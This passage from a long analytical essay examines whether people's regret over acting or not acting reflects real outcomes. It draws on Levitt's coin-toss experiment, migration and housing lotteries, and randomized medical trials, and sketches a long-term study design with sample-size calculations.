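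| Decided correctly, two months | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.46 (0.09) | 0.29 (0.02) |
| Would decide the same again, two months | 0.24 (0.03) | 0.29 (0.08) | 0.22 (0.03) |
| Happiness, six months | 0.48 (0.21) | 2.15 (0.65) | −0.08 (0.19) |
| Better off than at the toss, six months | 0.17 (0.04) | 0.41 (0.11) | 0.09 (0.04) |

Across all decisions, changing had no detectable effect on happiness after two months, but it made people much more likely to judge their decision correct. An increase of 0.33 would result if 33 of every 100 people swayed by the coin called their decision correct after changing but would have called it wrong after staying.

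This split is clearest for the less important decisions. Making a change had almost no effect on happiness at either two or six months, and the standard errors are small enough to rule out a gain of more than about 0.3 points. Yet people who had held back were much less satisfied with their decision. This pattern fits the experience account.

A supporter of the outcome account could reply that a rating of overall happiness can miss real improvements. Someone who loses weight on a diet may be healthier and glad to have started, but still rate their happiness the same as before. Their positive view of the decision would then reflect a real improvement in their health.

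For the important decisions, it isn't clear that there was a split between people's happiness and their views of their decisions. The estimate for happiness at two months is so imprecise that the true effect could be a gain of 1.5 points. People may also recognise a good decision before it makes them happier. Someone who has left a bad relationship may be lonely after two months and still know that leaving was right. The gain in happiness at six months fits this explanation.

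Across all decisions, judging the decision correct at two months was only weakly correlated with happiness at six months (0.10), less than with happiness at two months (0.18). We might expect a stronger correlation if people's verdicts forecast their later happiness, but happiness depends on so many other things that even accurate verdicts might predict it poorly.

### Which changes people approve of

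People who tossed a coin over whether to break a bad habit are the best example of being satisfied with a decision that didn't work out. Those who tried because of the coin toss were more likely to think they had decided correctly, although they were no happier and may have been slightly less happy. Friends reported that only 21% of those who tried had broken the habit after two months, and 24% after six. These people seem to have approved of trying even when it failed, much as readers of stories expected people to take comfort from having tried.

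But almost everyone thinks people should try to break bad habits. People also reliably judged their decisions more favorably when they quit smoking, dieted, joined a gym, signed up for a running event, gave up drinking, volunteered, asked for a raise, started a business or ended a relationship. Most of these are things people feel they ought to do. Splurging is an action too, but people swayed into it were less likely to say they would do it again. So people don't seem to approve of a choice merely because they acted. As with exam answers and penalties, whether they think it was the right thing to do may matter more.

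Quitting a job is missing from the list, even though it had one of the largest estimated effects on happiness at six months. In the first two months, the coin toss changed the decisions of only 6% of the people who asked about their jobs, so a real effect on how they judged those decisions would have been easy to miss.

After only two months, Levitt's participants preferred having made a change, whereas the stories about shareholders and students suggest that people regret actions more at first. The two findings are compatible because the action effect applies when acting and not acting turn out equally badly, while Levitt's averages include both good and bad results. People whose change went badly may well have regretted it more than people who stayed and were unhappy, but Levitt does not report their verdicts separately.

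Tossing a coin may also have led people to blame themselves less for their decisions. Levitt suggests that people may let a coin decide to avoid regret, since they regret what they control. Yeung's participants attributed more responsibility for actions than for inactions, so a coin toss might reduce blame more when people act. If so, people who resign without tossing a coin would be less satisfied with their choice than we would expect from the experiment.

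### Other ways the coin could affect happiness

The calculation assumes that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. It attributes the small difference in happiness between the groups to the 11% of people whose decisions the coin changed, so any other effect of the coin on happiness is multiplied by about nine. If getting heads made people 0.1 points happier six months later, whatever they did, the estimate would be about 0.9 points too high.

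Feeling good about obeying the coin, or guilty about defying it, doesn't explain the results well. After two months, three-quarters of the people who got tails had obeyed, compared with half of those who got heads, so these feelings would have made staying look better. After six months, about 60% of each group had done what the coin said, so the effect would have roughly cancelled out.

Other feelings could affect one group more than the other. Someone told to resign who can't go through with it may feel like a coward for months, which would make change look less beneficial than it is. Someone who secretly hoped the coin would favor change may resent being told to stay, which would have the opposite effect. None of Levitt's checks covers these feelings.

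The coin also affected when people changed. Across all decisions, about 25% of the tails group had made the change after two months and 40% after six, compared with 50% and 60% of the heads group. If the people who answered the two surveys were similar, about three in eight of the changes in the tails group were made between the surveys, but only one in six of those in the heads group. The benefits of important changes may take months to appear, as the results at two months suggest. More of the heads group would then have got through the difficult start, and it would be wrong to attribute the whole benefit to the people whose decision the coin swayed, as the calculation does.

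### Missing and misleading answers

Only 36% of the tosses about important decisions led to usable answers at six months, partly because the experiment ended before some people's second survey was due. Participants received podcast material for answering, and Freakonomics also held a prize draw for a trip, cash and books. Such rewards may increase the number of respondents without making them representative.

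Levitt used the friends' reports to examine which participants hadn't answered the survey. At six months, 75% of participants answered if their friend's account matched the coin toss, compared with 68% if it didn't. He calculates that this difference could explain 25–30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions. The extra answers come from people who got heads and changed, and from people who got tails and stayed. They would probably pull the estimate of 2.15 points towards the ordinary difference between changers and stayers, which was about one point. The estimate would then be too low, although Levitt points out that the bias could also go the other way.

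People who were happy after changing were especially likely to answer the survey too. He estimates that this exaggerates the ordinary one-point difference by about 20%. This bias should have little effect on the estimate from the coin, because both coin-toss groups contain happy people who changed.

A more serious problem would arise if happy people were especially likely to answer after heads, and unhappy people after tails. The table shows the share of participants who answered the six-month survey about an important decision, grouped by how happy their friend thought they were.

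| Friend's view of the participant | Got heads | Got tails |
|---|---|---|
| Happier than average | 77% | 75% |
| Less happy than average | 66% | 63% |

The response rates show no sign of this bias, but they come from only 478 people, all of whom had named a friend who replied. Heads could still have raised the response rate of happy people by up to 15 percentage points more than that of unhappy people. The same bias did appear at six months for the less important decisions. The estimated effect on happiness for those decisions was about zero, so the true effect may be slightly negative.

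Participants may also have given untrue answers. At two months, 61% said they had followed the coin on an important decision, while by their friends' accounts 57% had. At six months, the friends' figure was slightly higher than the participants' own. If some participants falsely claimed to have followed the coin, the estimated gain would be too small, because the coin would seem to have swayed more people than it did.

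People who make a drastic change may persuade themselves that they are happier, as the earlier evidence on self-justification suggests, so Levitt compared participants' ratings of their own happiness with ratings from their friends. In the 323 pairs where both participant and friend answered at six months, people who made a change rated themselves 1.3 points happier on average than those who didn't, and the difference in their friends' ratings was 1.4 points. Guo objects that people who have wrongly convinced themselves they are happier can easily convince their friends too.

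This check also applies only to the ordinary comparison between changers and stayers. When Levitt repeated the coin calculation with these pairs, the standard error was almost three points, too large for the result to be informative. He says he regrets that the friends never judged the decision itself. The large effect on decision satisfaction therefore rests entirely on participants' own reports.

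Participants may also have guessed what Levitt hoped to find, although he told them only that they would help research into decision-making, and he mixed unrelated questions into the surveys. If they had praised change to please him, we would expect higher happiness ratings for all kinds of decision at both times, which he didn't find. The verdicts did rise for both kinds of decision, so this explanation is harder to rule out for the verdicts.

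### Is the gain too large?

A gain of 2.15 points is large for a change that people could hardly decide whether to make. Bjerk (2025), in *Understanding IV Versus OLS Estimates of Treatment Effects*, suggests checking such studies by comparing the estimate with the ordinary difference in outcomes between people who took the option and those who did not. The two should differ in the direction we would expect from the kind of people who take it.

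For Levitt's important decisions, people who changed were 1.0 points happier at six months than those who stayed. This ordinary difference is lower than the true gain, as we would expect given that people who dislike their jobs are more likely to leave, but the gap is large. In the model of job offers, people who needed no push had better offers than people at the margin. If that holds here, the average person who changed gained at least 2.15 points, and without the change would have been at least 1.1 points less happy than those who did stay.

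That could be true of people in miserable jobs. But Levitt had already adjusted for everyone's happiness before the toss, so most of this difference would have to come from problems that had not yet affected their happiness. 2.15 seems more likely to be an overestimate. Chance alone could account for the gap, since a true gain of one point is within the plausible range. Even one point would be a substantial benefit for people who couldn't choose.

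The estimates for single decisions are far less certain. The table shows the important decisions that attracted the most tosses.

| Decision | Extra changes after heads, six months | Estimated gain in happiness (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Quit a job | 7 points | 5.2 (2.3) |
| End a relationship | 16 points | 2.7 (1.3) |
| Return to education | 13 points | 0.0 (1.3) |
| Start a business | 8 points | 5.3 (5.7) |
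| Move | 9 points | 3.2 (2.8) |
| Quit smoking | 15 points | −1.1 (2.0) |
| Have a child | 19 points | −0.5 (1.3) |

Only the first two gains are statistically significant. About 900 people answered the six-month survey about quitting a job, and about 60 of them decided differently because of the coin toss. On a scale that ends at 10, those people could gain 5.2 points only if they would have averaged less than 5 by staying, but the average for important decisions was about 7. The gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 9.7 points.

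Estimates like these become meaningless when the coin toss changes almost nobody's decision. At two months, heads had raised the share of people who moved by only 0.4 percentage points. Dividing by such a small number gives an estimated gain of 56 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 451.

The longest outside critique is *Randomised experiment* (2018) by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. It calls the gain from quitting a job "ludicrously, insanely big" and notes that the largest results in a long list are likely to be overestimates. 80,000 Hours also finds it suspicious that almost none of the effects were present at two months. It still considers the experiment good but not decisive evidence for quitting a job or ending a relationship when someone is genuinely unsure.

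Both significant gains came from decisions to leave something, and these two decisions account for about half of the six-month answers on important decisions. The combined estimate of 2.15 may therefore reflect the effect of leaving more than the effect of change in general. Returning to education showed no gain, but its standard error is too large to be sure that its effect differs from the rest.

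### Who took part, and for how long

The participants were mostly young, male, highly educated and recruited through Freakonomics media, and they had sought out a coin toss to settle their problem. They may be unusually prone to putting off changes for too long, in which case other people would gain less from being pushed to change. Levitt replies that, if so, those who made a change should have been happier within two months. But that assumes the benefits come quickly, and his own results suggest that they take longer for important changes.

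Levitt's 2016 version divides the six-month results for important decisions by type of participant. The estimated gain was 3.1 points for people with incomes above $50,000 and 0.6 for those below. 80,000 Hours suggests that people with more money may cope better with a period out of work, but the difference between the income groups could be due to chance. The gain was 1.8 for people who had been uncertain whether they would change and 2.7 for those who had been leaning one way. The estimate for the uncertain group, who seemed closest to the margin, has a standard error of 1.1, so it is consistent with no gain.

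The happiness ratings also leave out the other people a decision affects. A person may be happier after ending a relationship while their former partner or children are not.

Levitt's last survey came six months after the toss. He notes that people had not yet got used to their new lives by then, and the gain could have shrunk, grown or reversed later. Six months is clearly too short to judge some decisions, such as trying for a baby, since nobody who did so because of the coin could have learned much about being a parent by then.

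The temporal pattern concerns much longer periods, and the experiment can't show whether it occurred. Levitt asked people only once, at two months, whether they had decided correctly, so we don't know whether those who stayed grew less satisfied with their choice over time or those who changed grew more satisfied.

There seems to be no published replication or reanalysis of the experiment. Levitt doubts he could get reliable answers about happiness from the same people now, because the study's purpose and results are public.

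## Lotteries and medical trials that assign change or no change

In Levitt's study, a coin toss swayed people who were already torn about a decision, and he followed them for only six months. Governments have used lotteries to decide which applicants could make much bigger changes, and researchers have followed winners and losers for ten years or more. Medical researchers also use chance to settle large decisions, such as whether a patient has an operation, and in at least one trial they asked patients how much they regretted the decision.

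### Moving from Tonga to New Zealand

In 2002 New Zealand began letting 250 Tongans a year settle permanently under the Pacific Access Category scheme. A random ballot picks the winners, and in the early years about one entrant in ten won. Winners had six months to find a full-time job in New Zealand and could bring their spouse and children.

Stillman, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *Miserable Migrants*, compared winners with people who had entered the same ballots and lost. They interviewed both groups when the migrants had been in New Zealand for about a year, and again almost three years later. Their calculation works like Levitt's, but the ballot affected what people did much more than the coin did. More than 80% of the winners in the survey had moved, and at first none of the losers had found another way into New Zealand. The calculation therefore multiplies any other effect of winning,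 such as relief, by only about 1.2, compared with nine for the coin.

| Measure | Effect of moving, after one year | Effect of moving, after four years | Average for losers, after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly wage | +NZ$321 | +NZ$406 | NZ$105 |
| Happiness (1 to 5) | −0.1, within chance | −0.7 | 4.3 |
| Other mental health questions (4 to 20) | +1.8 | +3.2 | 12.5 |
| Place on a ladder from poorest to richest (1 to 10) | Not asked | 0.0 | 6.1 |
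| Place on a ladder of respect (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.9 | 6.8 |
| Income meets everyday needs (1 to 4) | Not asked | +0.3 | 2.2 |

The losers missed out on much higher wages, but they reported feeling happy for more of the past month than the winners who moved. The winners did better on the other mental health questions, about feeling calm, cheerful, nervous or downhearted. The winners in the survey were more likely to have had a job before the move, but adjusting for this and other differences changed the results little.

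Lost status may explain part of the fall in happiness. Many of the migrants had been nurses, teachers or public servants, and had earned more than 73% of people in Tonga. In New Zealand they began as farmhands, cleaners and labourers, earning about three-quarters of the typical wage.

The gain in mental health grew between the two surveys because the lottery losers' average on the four questions fell from 15.0 to 12.5, while Tonga was in recession. The migrants' own scores seem to have fallen slightly too. The wider gap still counts as a benefit of moving, but a migrant would not have noticed it as an improvement.

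Stillman and colleagues also asked the migrants where they had stood on the two ladders when they lived in Tonga. On the ladder from poorest to richest, both men and women said they had stood about 0.7 steps lower then than they did now. Yet the people who had stayed in Tonga placed themselves as high as the migrants now did. Stillman and colleagues suspect that migrants had come to judge their old lives by New Zealand standards, and warn that such recollections may not reliably reflect real changes.

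This matters for regret because people who look back on a decision make the same sort of comparison. If moving makes the old life look worse than it seemed at the time, people who moved will be too pleased with their choice. But the recollections may be the better measure here. A migrant who compares the two lives rates both on one ladder, while the experiment compares ratings on a New Zealand ladder with ratings on a Tongan one. The sixth step may mean a better life in New Zealand, where incomes are several times higher.

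The material gain lasted. In *The Long-Term Impacts of International Migration*, Gibson, McKenzie and colleagues (2015) surveyed a larger group of entrants almost ten years after the first migrants left. Moving had raised weekly earnings by about NZ$340, while lottery losers earned an average of NZ$126 a week. By then moving made no detectable difference to people's places on either ladder, although after four years the migrants had stood almost a step lower on the ladder of respect. The gain on the full mental health scale was 0.87 points, less than half the 1.94 points measured after one year. That scale combines the happiness question with others, so it doesn't show whether migrants were still less happy.

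### Moving to Opportunity

The Moving to Opportunity programme, an American experiment, produced almost the opposite pattern. Between 1994 and 1998, it enrolled 4,604 families living in public housing in very poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. A lottery gave some families a voucher towards private rent that they could use only in low-poverty areas, some an ordinary voucher without that restriction, and the rest nothing. About half of the families offered a voucher used it to move.

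Ludwig and colleagues (2012), in *Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults*, interviewed 3,273 of the adults 10 to 15 years later. The table shows the effect of being offered either voucher, in standard deviations.

| Outcome for adults | Effect of the offer | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Work, income and reliance on benefits | No detectable effect | – |
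| Physical health | +0.06 | 12% |
| Mental health | +0.07 | 8% |
| Happiness | +0.10 | 1.3% |

If the offer affected only the families who used it, moving raised happiness by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Ludwig and colleagues found that a fall of 13 percentage points in a neighbourhood's poverty rate went with as large a gain in happiness as a $13,000 difference in income between people. The average income in the group without vouchers was $20,000. The evidence for the effect is good but not overwhelming, because a strict correction for testing four outcomes would raise the p-value from 1.3% to just over 5%.

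Many observers found the results disappointing because Congress had hoped the programme would raise earnings. But over three-quarters of the families gave escaping gangs and drugs as one of their two main reasons for wanting to move, and only about 6% mentioned getting a job. Earnings were therefore a poor measure of whether most families got what they wanted from moving.

The two lotteries also cast doubt on the idea that living among richer people generally makes movers unhappy, because the American families moved to richer neighbourhoods too and were happier. Losing their occupations may have hurt the Tongans more than having wealthier neighbours did, but this is only a guess, since the two moves differed in many other ways.

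A year after the American lottery, families who lost lived in areas where 50% of residents were poor, on average, compared with 34% for families offered vouchers. After 10 to 15 years the gap had narrowed, with figures of 31% and about 28%, mainly because the families who lost had moved to better areas by themselves. The experiment therefore measures the effect of moving earlier more than the effect of moving at all.

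Whether regret matches real outcomes also depends on whose outcomes we consider. According to *Moving to Opportunity*, a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL, children who were under 13 when their families moved were more likely to go to college and had substantially higher incomes as adults. Those who were 13 or older did slightly worse than if they had stayed. A mother who regrets turning down a voucher might therefore be right if she had a five-year-old but wrong if she had a fifteen-year-old, even if her own life would have gone the same way in both cases.

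### Who enters a lottery

Everyone in these experiments had asked for the change. In the model of job offers, they resemble people whose offer looked well above the threshold, while the outcome account depends on people whose offer was close to it. The large wage gain among Tongans who wanted to leave therefore doesn't show that Tongans who never applied were too cautious, since some of them may have had good jobs, sick parents or poor English.

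A loss among eager applicants would be better evidence about people who were unsure than a gain would, as it was with share trading. But the argument is weaker for migration, because people may knowingly give up some happiness for a higher income or their children's future.

The losers are also a poor match for Peter. He turned down a job he could have had, whereas they tried to leave and were refused. They may be disappointed, but they have no decision to blame themselves for. The winners who stayed are the closest match. Gibson and colleagues count 60 of them among the 367 people who won between 2002 and 2005, but some stayed because they couldn't meet the conditions, such as finding a job in time. Neither lottery study reports whether people regretted anything, so we can compare how the two options turned out but not how people felt about their choices.

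### A scale for regret

Medical researchers have a standard questionnaire for this purpose, the Decision Regret Scale. According to *Effect of Significant Postoperative Complications on Decision Regret After Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, a study of weight-loss surgery, Brehaut and colleagues developed it for decisions about hormone replacement therapy. Patients say how far they agree with five statements along these lines:

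1. The decision was right.
2. I regret the choice.
3. Given another chance, I would choose the same way.
4. The choice harmed me badly.
5. The decision was wise.

Each answer is worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, with more points for answers that suggest more regret, and the patient's score is the average. A patient who neither agrees nor disagrees with any of the statements scores 50.

Only the second statement mentions regret. The first, third and fifth measure satisfaction with the decision, and the fourth is about the result. A patient with a painful complication can therefore get a higher score without feeling any regret, so the scale is less suitable for separating results from experience and works best when the results are the same.

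Researchers also disagree about where to set the cutoff for regret. A patient who mildly approves of the decision on four of the statements and is neutral on the fifth would score 30. *Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy* would class this as moderate to strong regret because its cutoff is 26. The appendicitis trial described next would class it as low because it counts only scores above 50 as high.

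### Antibiotics or surgery for appendicitis

Trials that randomly assign treatment and report this scale alongside health results seem to be rare. One such trial compared antibiotics with surgical removal of the appendix in 1,552 American adults. After 30 days the two groups were equally healthy. *Randomized clinical trials comparing antibiotic therapy with appendicectomy for uncomplicated acute appendicitis*, which combines several trials, reports an average quality of life of 0.92 after antibiotics and 0.91 after surgery, where 1 is full health.

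Regret differed between patients treated with antibiotics and those treated with surgery. *Perception of Treatment Success and Impact on Function with Antibiotics or Appendectomy* (Thompson, Voldal and colleagues, 2023) reports the odds of several outcomes after antibiotics relative to surgery. A figure above 1 means the outcome was more common after antibiotics.

| Outcome after 30 days | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
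|---|---|
| High regret | 2.97 (2.05 to 4.31) |
| Dissatisfied with treatment | 1.98 (1.25 to 3.12) |
| Problems with usual activities | 0.81 (0.62 to 1.07) |
| Missed more than 10 days of work | 0.39 (0.27 to 0.56) |

About 10% of participants had high regret, so the first figure implies roughly 15% after antibiotics and 5% after surgery. Patients who took antibiotics regretted their treatment more even though they were as healthy and got back to work sooner.

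Equal results with unequal regret seem to fit the experience account. The patients who avoided surgery, the more drastic option, had more regret, but this isn't clear evidence of an inaction effect because taking antibiotics is also an action. Surgery is the usual treatment for appendicitis, so norm theory would predict more regret among patients who went without it, whether or not they thought of antibiotics as waiting.

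The results may not have been equal for long, either. Nearly three in ten patients in the antibiotics group had their appendix removed within 90 days, according to *A randomized trial comparing antibiotics with appendectomy for appendicitis* (2020), and UW Surgery's *Antibiotics for appendicitis* reports that just under half had done so within four years. Patients whose first treatment had failed by day 30 had much more regret than anyone else, but those who had avoided surgery so far also had more regret than the surgical patients. They may have disliked living with an appendix that could flare up again. If so, their regret reflected a real disadvantage that measuring health on a single day would miss.

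Some of the regret does seem to be related to medical risk. An appendicolith, a hard deposit in the appendix, makes complications and later surgery more likely after antibiotics. Having one was associated with nearly twice the odds of high regret among patients who took antibiotics, but made no clear difference among those who had surgery. Thompson and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory, but we would expect this pattern if regret partly depended on how good the treatment was for the patient. However, complications did not explain the difference in regret between the two treatments.

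Expectations could also matter. Patients told they will get antibiotics expect to avoid an operation, and some then need one, while surgical patients get the operation they expected. The antibiotic group could therefore be more disappointed, and the scale doesn't measure disappointment separately from regret.

Thompson and colleagues analysed regret only at 30 days, so their results don't show whether regret changes over time and are weak evidence about regrets that people have carried for decades. To find out whether the extra regret lasts, researchers would have to ask patients again once the patients knew how the treatment had worked out.

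### Watching and waiting with early cancer

Some cancer trials come closer to comparing action with inaction. Ductal carcinoma in situ is a growth of abnormal cells in the milk ducts of the breast that may become an invasive cancer. The COMET trial assigned 957 women with a low-risk form to surgery or regular monitoring. After two years, 5.9% of the surgery group and 4.2% of the monitoring group had invasive cancer in the same breast, according to *The Canadian Breast Cancer Symposium 2025*, so monitoring did no worse.

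*Patient-reported outcomes for low-risk ductal carcinoma in situ* (Partridge, Hyslop and Rosenberg, 2025) describes how the women felt. Cancer Health reports that quality of life, anxiety, depression and worry were similar in both groups throughout the two years. So waiting did not seem harder to live with, at least while it was going well. Cancer Health does not list regret among the outcomes, and anxiety is a poor substitute because it concerns what may happen rather than what one has done. Two years is also a short time to learn whether waiting was a mistake.

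In a British trial of men with early prostate cancer, about 97% survived the disease for 15 years, whether they were assigned to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy, Cancer Health reports. But surgery and radiotherapy can cause urinary and sexual problems for up to 12 years, according to Cancer World. If regret follows results, the men who had prompt treatment should regret it more on average. If men mainly regret doing too little about a cancer, those assigned to monitoring should have more regret. The survival and side-effect data alone don't show which is true.

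Cancer trials select participants in almost the opposite way to the lotteries. Patients must be willing to accept either option, so people with a firm preference stay out. *Preferences of Treatment Strategies among Women with Low-Risk DCIS and Oncologists* reports that strong preferences made it hard to enrol women in three trials like COMET. The British trial closed early with 188 patients, according to the European Society for Medical Oncology. Those who do join are probably closer to undecided, and so more like the people whose choices the outcome account concerns.

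### Regret without responsibility

Random assignment makes the results comparable, but it may remove some of the regret we want to measure. Regret involves self-blame, and a patient whose treatment goes badly can blame the draw instead. As with the coin toss, this could reduce regret over acting (here, treatment) more than regret over waiting. A trial might then show no difference in regret where patients who chose for themselves would have felt one, or show a difference in the opposite direction.

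The appendicitis trial allows a limited comparison between patients who were assigned a treatment and patients who chose one. Another 510 patients declined random assignment and chose their own treatment, and high regret was again more common after antibiotics. Thompson and colleagues found no reliable difference in regret between the patients who chose and those who didn't, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Patients who insist on choosing may also differ from the others in how easily they feel regret.

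It also isn't clear what the assigned patients regretted. The questionnaire asked about the decision to "follow through with your initial treatment", but Thompson and colleagues think some patients may have answered about the decision to join the trial. A patient who had hoped for surgery and was assigned antibiotics could regret joining without having any view on which treatment was better.

Assignment does not always take the decision away, though. In COMET, nearly 44% of the women assigned to surgery chose monitoring instead, and 14% of those assigned to monitoring switched to surgery, according to the National Breast Cancer Coalition. Switching makes the two groups more alike, which hides some of the difference between the treatments. Because women could switch, a woman who stayed with monitoring knew she could have asked for surgery, and she may well blame herself for not asking if her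 cancer later spreads.

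## How to test whether acting leads to better outcomes

Levitt's study ended after six months, and the longer lottery studies didn't measure regret. To test whether regret tracks real outcomes or only how people later experience their decisions, a study would have to follow people who chose for themselves whether to act, and measure both their outcomes and their regret for years.

### Before the decision

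The study would begin with people who are undecided about something important, such as a job offer. They would describe their options, estimate the chance that they will act, and predict how satisfied they would be after one year and after five years, both if they act and if they don't. The researchers have to ask these questions before people decide, because people may remember their expectations differently once they know what happened.

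Every year, the researchers would also ask participants how good the option they turned down would have been. Suppose Peter rates the other job at 55 when he turns it down and at 80 ten years later. The results of people who took similar jobs would show which rating was closer to the truth.

People's stated chance of acting is only a rough guide to whether they are undecided. Among Levitt's participants who said they were certain to make a change, about 80% of those who got heads had made it two months later, compared with fewer than half of those who got tails. So a coin could sway many people who sounded certain. It had the least influence on people who thought a change unlikely, so researchers could save money by leaving out anyone who puts the chance close to zero.

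Researchers would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as acting and the date by which it must happen. For each decision, they should note which option requires the person to do something and which one changes their situation, since these can differ. When Levitt asked participants and their friends whether the participant had made the change, their answers conflicted about 10% of the time for important decisions and 17% for less important ones. A signed contract or an enrolment record would be more reliable than these reports.

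### The nudge

The researchers would then randomly assign the participants to three groups. One would get a nudge towards acting, one a nudge towards not acting, and the third no nudge. The researchers could estimate the effect of acting on the people whose decision the nudge swayed by comparing the two nudged groups, using the same calculation as for the coin toss.

It isn't clear that giving people information would change enough decisions for such a test. Levitt's website showed each visitor a randomly chosen fact about their decision, and which fact they saw made no detectable difference to what they did. But the two facts he gives as examples, both for people thinking of quitting their jobs, favoured quitting, so we can learn little from the comparison about whether facts on opposite sides would have swayed anyone.

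A coin toss sways people's decisions, but it also gives them something to blame. They might feel more responsible for their choice if researchers instead booked one group a meeting with the new employer and the other a meeting with their present manager. However, a useful meeting could itself improve either job, and the researchers would then wrongly attribute the improvement to the decision. The coin is therefore better for measuring results and the meeting for measuring regret. A large study could use both methods and randomly assign people to one of them.

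The third group, which is left alone, would help show whether the nudge itself changes regret. If the two nudges are equally strong, about the same share of people should act in the two nudged groups combined as in the third group. Lower average regret in the nudged groups would then suggest that people blamed the nudge instead of themselves.

Even if most people will be glad of such nudges afterwards, that may not be enough to justify them. Howard (2015) argues in *Transforming Others* that this kind of justification has limits when we decide on someone else's behalf. It would be safer to nudge only people who have asked for help deciding, as Levitt did.

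### Measuring results and regret separately

The researchers could measure results using income from pay records, physical health, mood at random moments of the day and reports from friends. None of these measures requires people to say whether they chose well. The researchers would ask people separately how much regret they had felt in the past week and whether they thought the decision was right.

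Answers to these two questions can differ greatly. Rocca, Samari and colleagues (2020), in *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion*, interviewed 667 American women a week after they had sought an abortion and every six months for five years. They estimate that 97.5% of the women thought at first that the decision had been right for them, rising to 99% after five years. Yet in the same project, 41% of the women who had an abortion close to their clinic's time limit reported some regret a week later, according to the Guttmacher Institute. A researcher who assumed that every woman who reported regret thought her decision was wrong would have badly misjudged these women's views.

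The approval figures may be somewhat too high, because only 37.5% of eligible women agreed to take part, and those with the most doubts may have been less willing. But Rocca and colleagues also counted "don't know" as a no, which would lower the figures.

This study is also rare in following the same regrets for years. The women's negative feelings declined during the first two years and then levelled off, as we would expect if regret over actions fades. But their relief and happiness declined in the same way, so the fading may not be specific to regret. The study also can't show whether regret over a decision not to act would have lasted longer.

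To test the role of missing feedback, the researchers would tell a randomly chosen part of the sample, perhaps after two years, how similar people who made the opposite choice had fared. They should use the results of people whose choices the nudge changed. A simple average for everyone who acted would be misleading, because those people usually had better offers than those who didn't act.

Any message about the option people didn't choose also draws their attention to it, and the roulette and mining games suggest that attention alone can increase regret. Another randomly chosen group should therefore get an equally vivid description of that option without learning how it turned out. If only the people who learn the outcome change their minds, and they do so in the direction it supports, then missing feedback affects how people judge their decisions.

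Some participants who hear that acting went well may then decide to act, which could distort the comparison of results. The researchers should therefore estimate the long-term gains from acting using only participants who weren't told how it went.

### What each account predicts

The table compares people whom the nudge swayed towards acting with people whom it swayed towards not acting.

| | Outcome account | Experience account | Mixture |
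|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Better after acting | About equal | Better after acting |
| Early regret | Equal until results appear, then higher after not acting | Higher after acting | Could go either way |
| Late regret | Higher after not acting, in line with the results | Higher after not acting, despite equal results | Higher after not acting, by more than the results explain |

Late regret is higher after not acting in all three columns, which is why surveys of old regrets can't separate the accounts.

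To find out how much of the late regret the results explain, the researchers could compare different kinds of decision. For each kind, they would estimate the gain from acting and the extra regret after not acting, then fit a line:

extra regret after not acting = a + b × gain from acting

Suppose accepting a job offer makes undecided people 1 point happier on average, while taking an evening course makes no difference. If the outcome account is right, people should regret declining the job more than accepting it, but regret skipping the course as much as taking it, so b will be positive and a will be zero. If the experience account is right, people will regret skipping the course more than taking it in the long run, even though they lost nothing on average, so a will be positive. If both accounts are partly right, a and b will both be positive.

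Researchers should average regret over everyone, including people who feel none, rather than count the people who feel regret. Suppose acting would make nine out of ten undecided people 1 point happier and the tenth 9 points less happy, so the average gain is zero. If all ten act, one person loses 9 points, and if none act, nine people miss out on 1 point each. The total loss is 9 points either way, but counting regretful people would give nine inaction regrets for every action regret. If regret is proportional to the loss, average regret will be the same in both cases.

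### How many people the study needs

Suppose that acting makes people 0.5 points happier on a ten-point scale. If the nudge changes the decisions of only 11% of participants, the average difference between the two nudged groups will be 11% of 0.5, or 0.055 points. The study has to detect this difference even though happiness varies between people with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, based on Levitt's description of half a point as nearly one-fifth of a standard deviation.

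Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (5% significance). For two equal groups, the total number of people is then:

people needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2.5² ÷ (0.5 × share swayed)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Share of people the nudge sways | Difference between the groups | People needed |
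|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 800 |
| 36% | 0.18 | 6,000 |
| 22% | 0.11 | 16,000 |
| 11% | 0.055 | 65,000 |

The 11% and 36% are the coin's effects after two months on important and less important decisions, respectively. Halving the share of people swayed by the coin quadruples the number of people the test needs. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* calls this the inverse-square rule. The increase is smaller if the people who would gain most are also the most likely to respond to the coin, but it would be unwise to count on this because undecided people may have little idea which option would suit them.

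Given the standard error Levitt reports for important decisions at six months, his study had only about a 12% chance of detecting a gain of 0.5 points. When the true gain is modest, a study this small will usually miss it, and any significant estimate will be too large.

The version with 6,000 people is affordable, but it would cover decisions like whether to diet or get a tattoo, which people seldom regret for decades. The share of people swayed also shrinks as people in the other group make the change on their own. For less important decisions, that share had fallen from 36% to 30% by six months, which would raise the number of people needed to about 9,000. The share could be much lower after ten years, so late regret is the hardest to compare, even though it matters most for the temporal pattern.

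J-PAL warns that researchers often expect a nudge to work better than it does. An earlier World Bank post suggests several remedies, including surveying people more often and limiting the study to people who are likely to respond.

Levitt's data show roughly how much these remedies could help. People's happiness ratings at two and six months had a correlation of 0.47. If any two surveys correlate this strongly, averaging four per person would reduce the required sample from 65,000 to about 39,000. Limiting the study to people likely to follow the coin could help even more. Across all decisions, the coin still shifted choices by 31 percentage points at six months among people who had said they would probably follow it, but by only 6 points among the rest. However, people willing to follow a coin may differ from everyone else.

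People also drop out. Rocca and colleagues paid participants $50 for each of up to 11 interviews, and interviewed 71% of the original participants in the last two years. If a study kept the same share, it would have to start with about 92,000 people to finish with 65,000, and the payments to those who finished could come to $36 million.

These figures don't include the group left alone, which can be smaller than the other two. The test of feedback needs far fewer people because everyone assigned to get feedback receives it. About 800 people would be enough to detect an effect on regret of one-fifth of a standard deviation.

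### Cheaper designs

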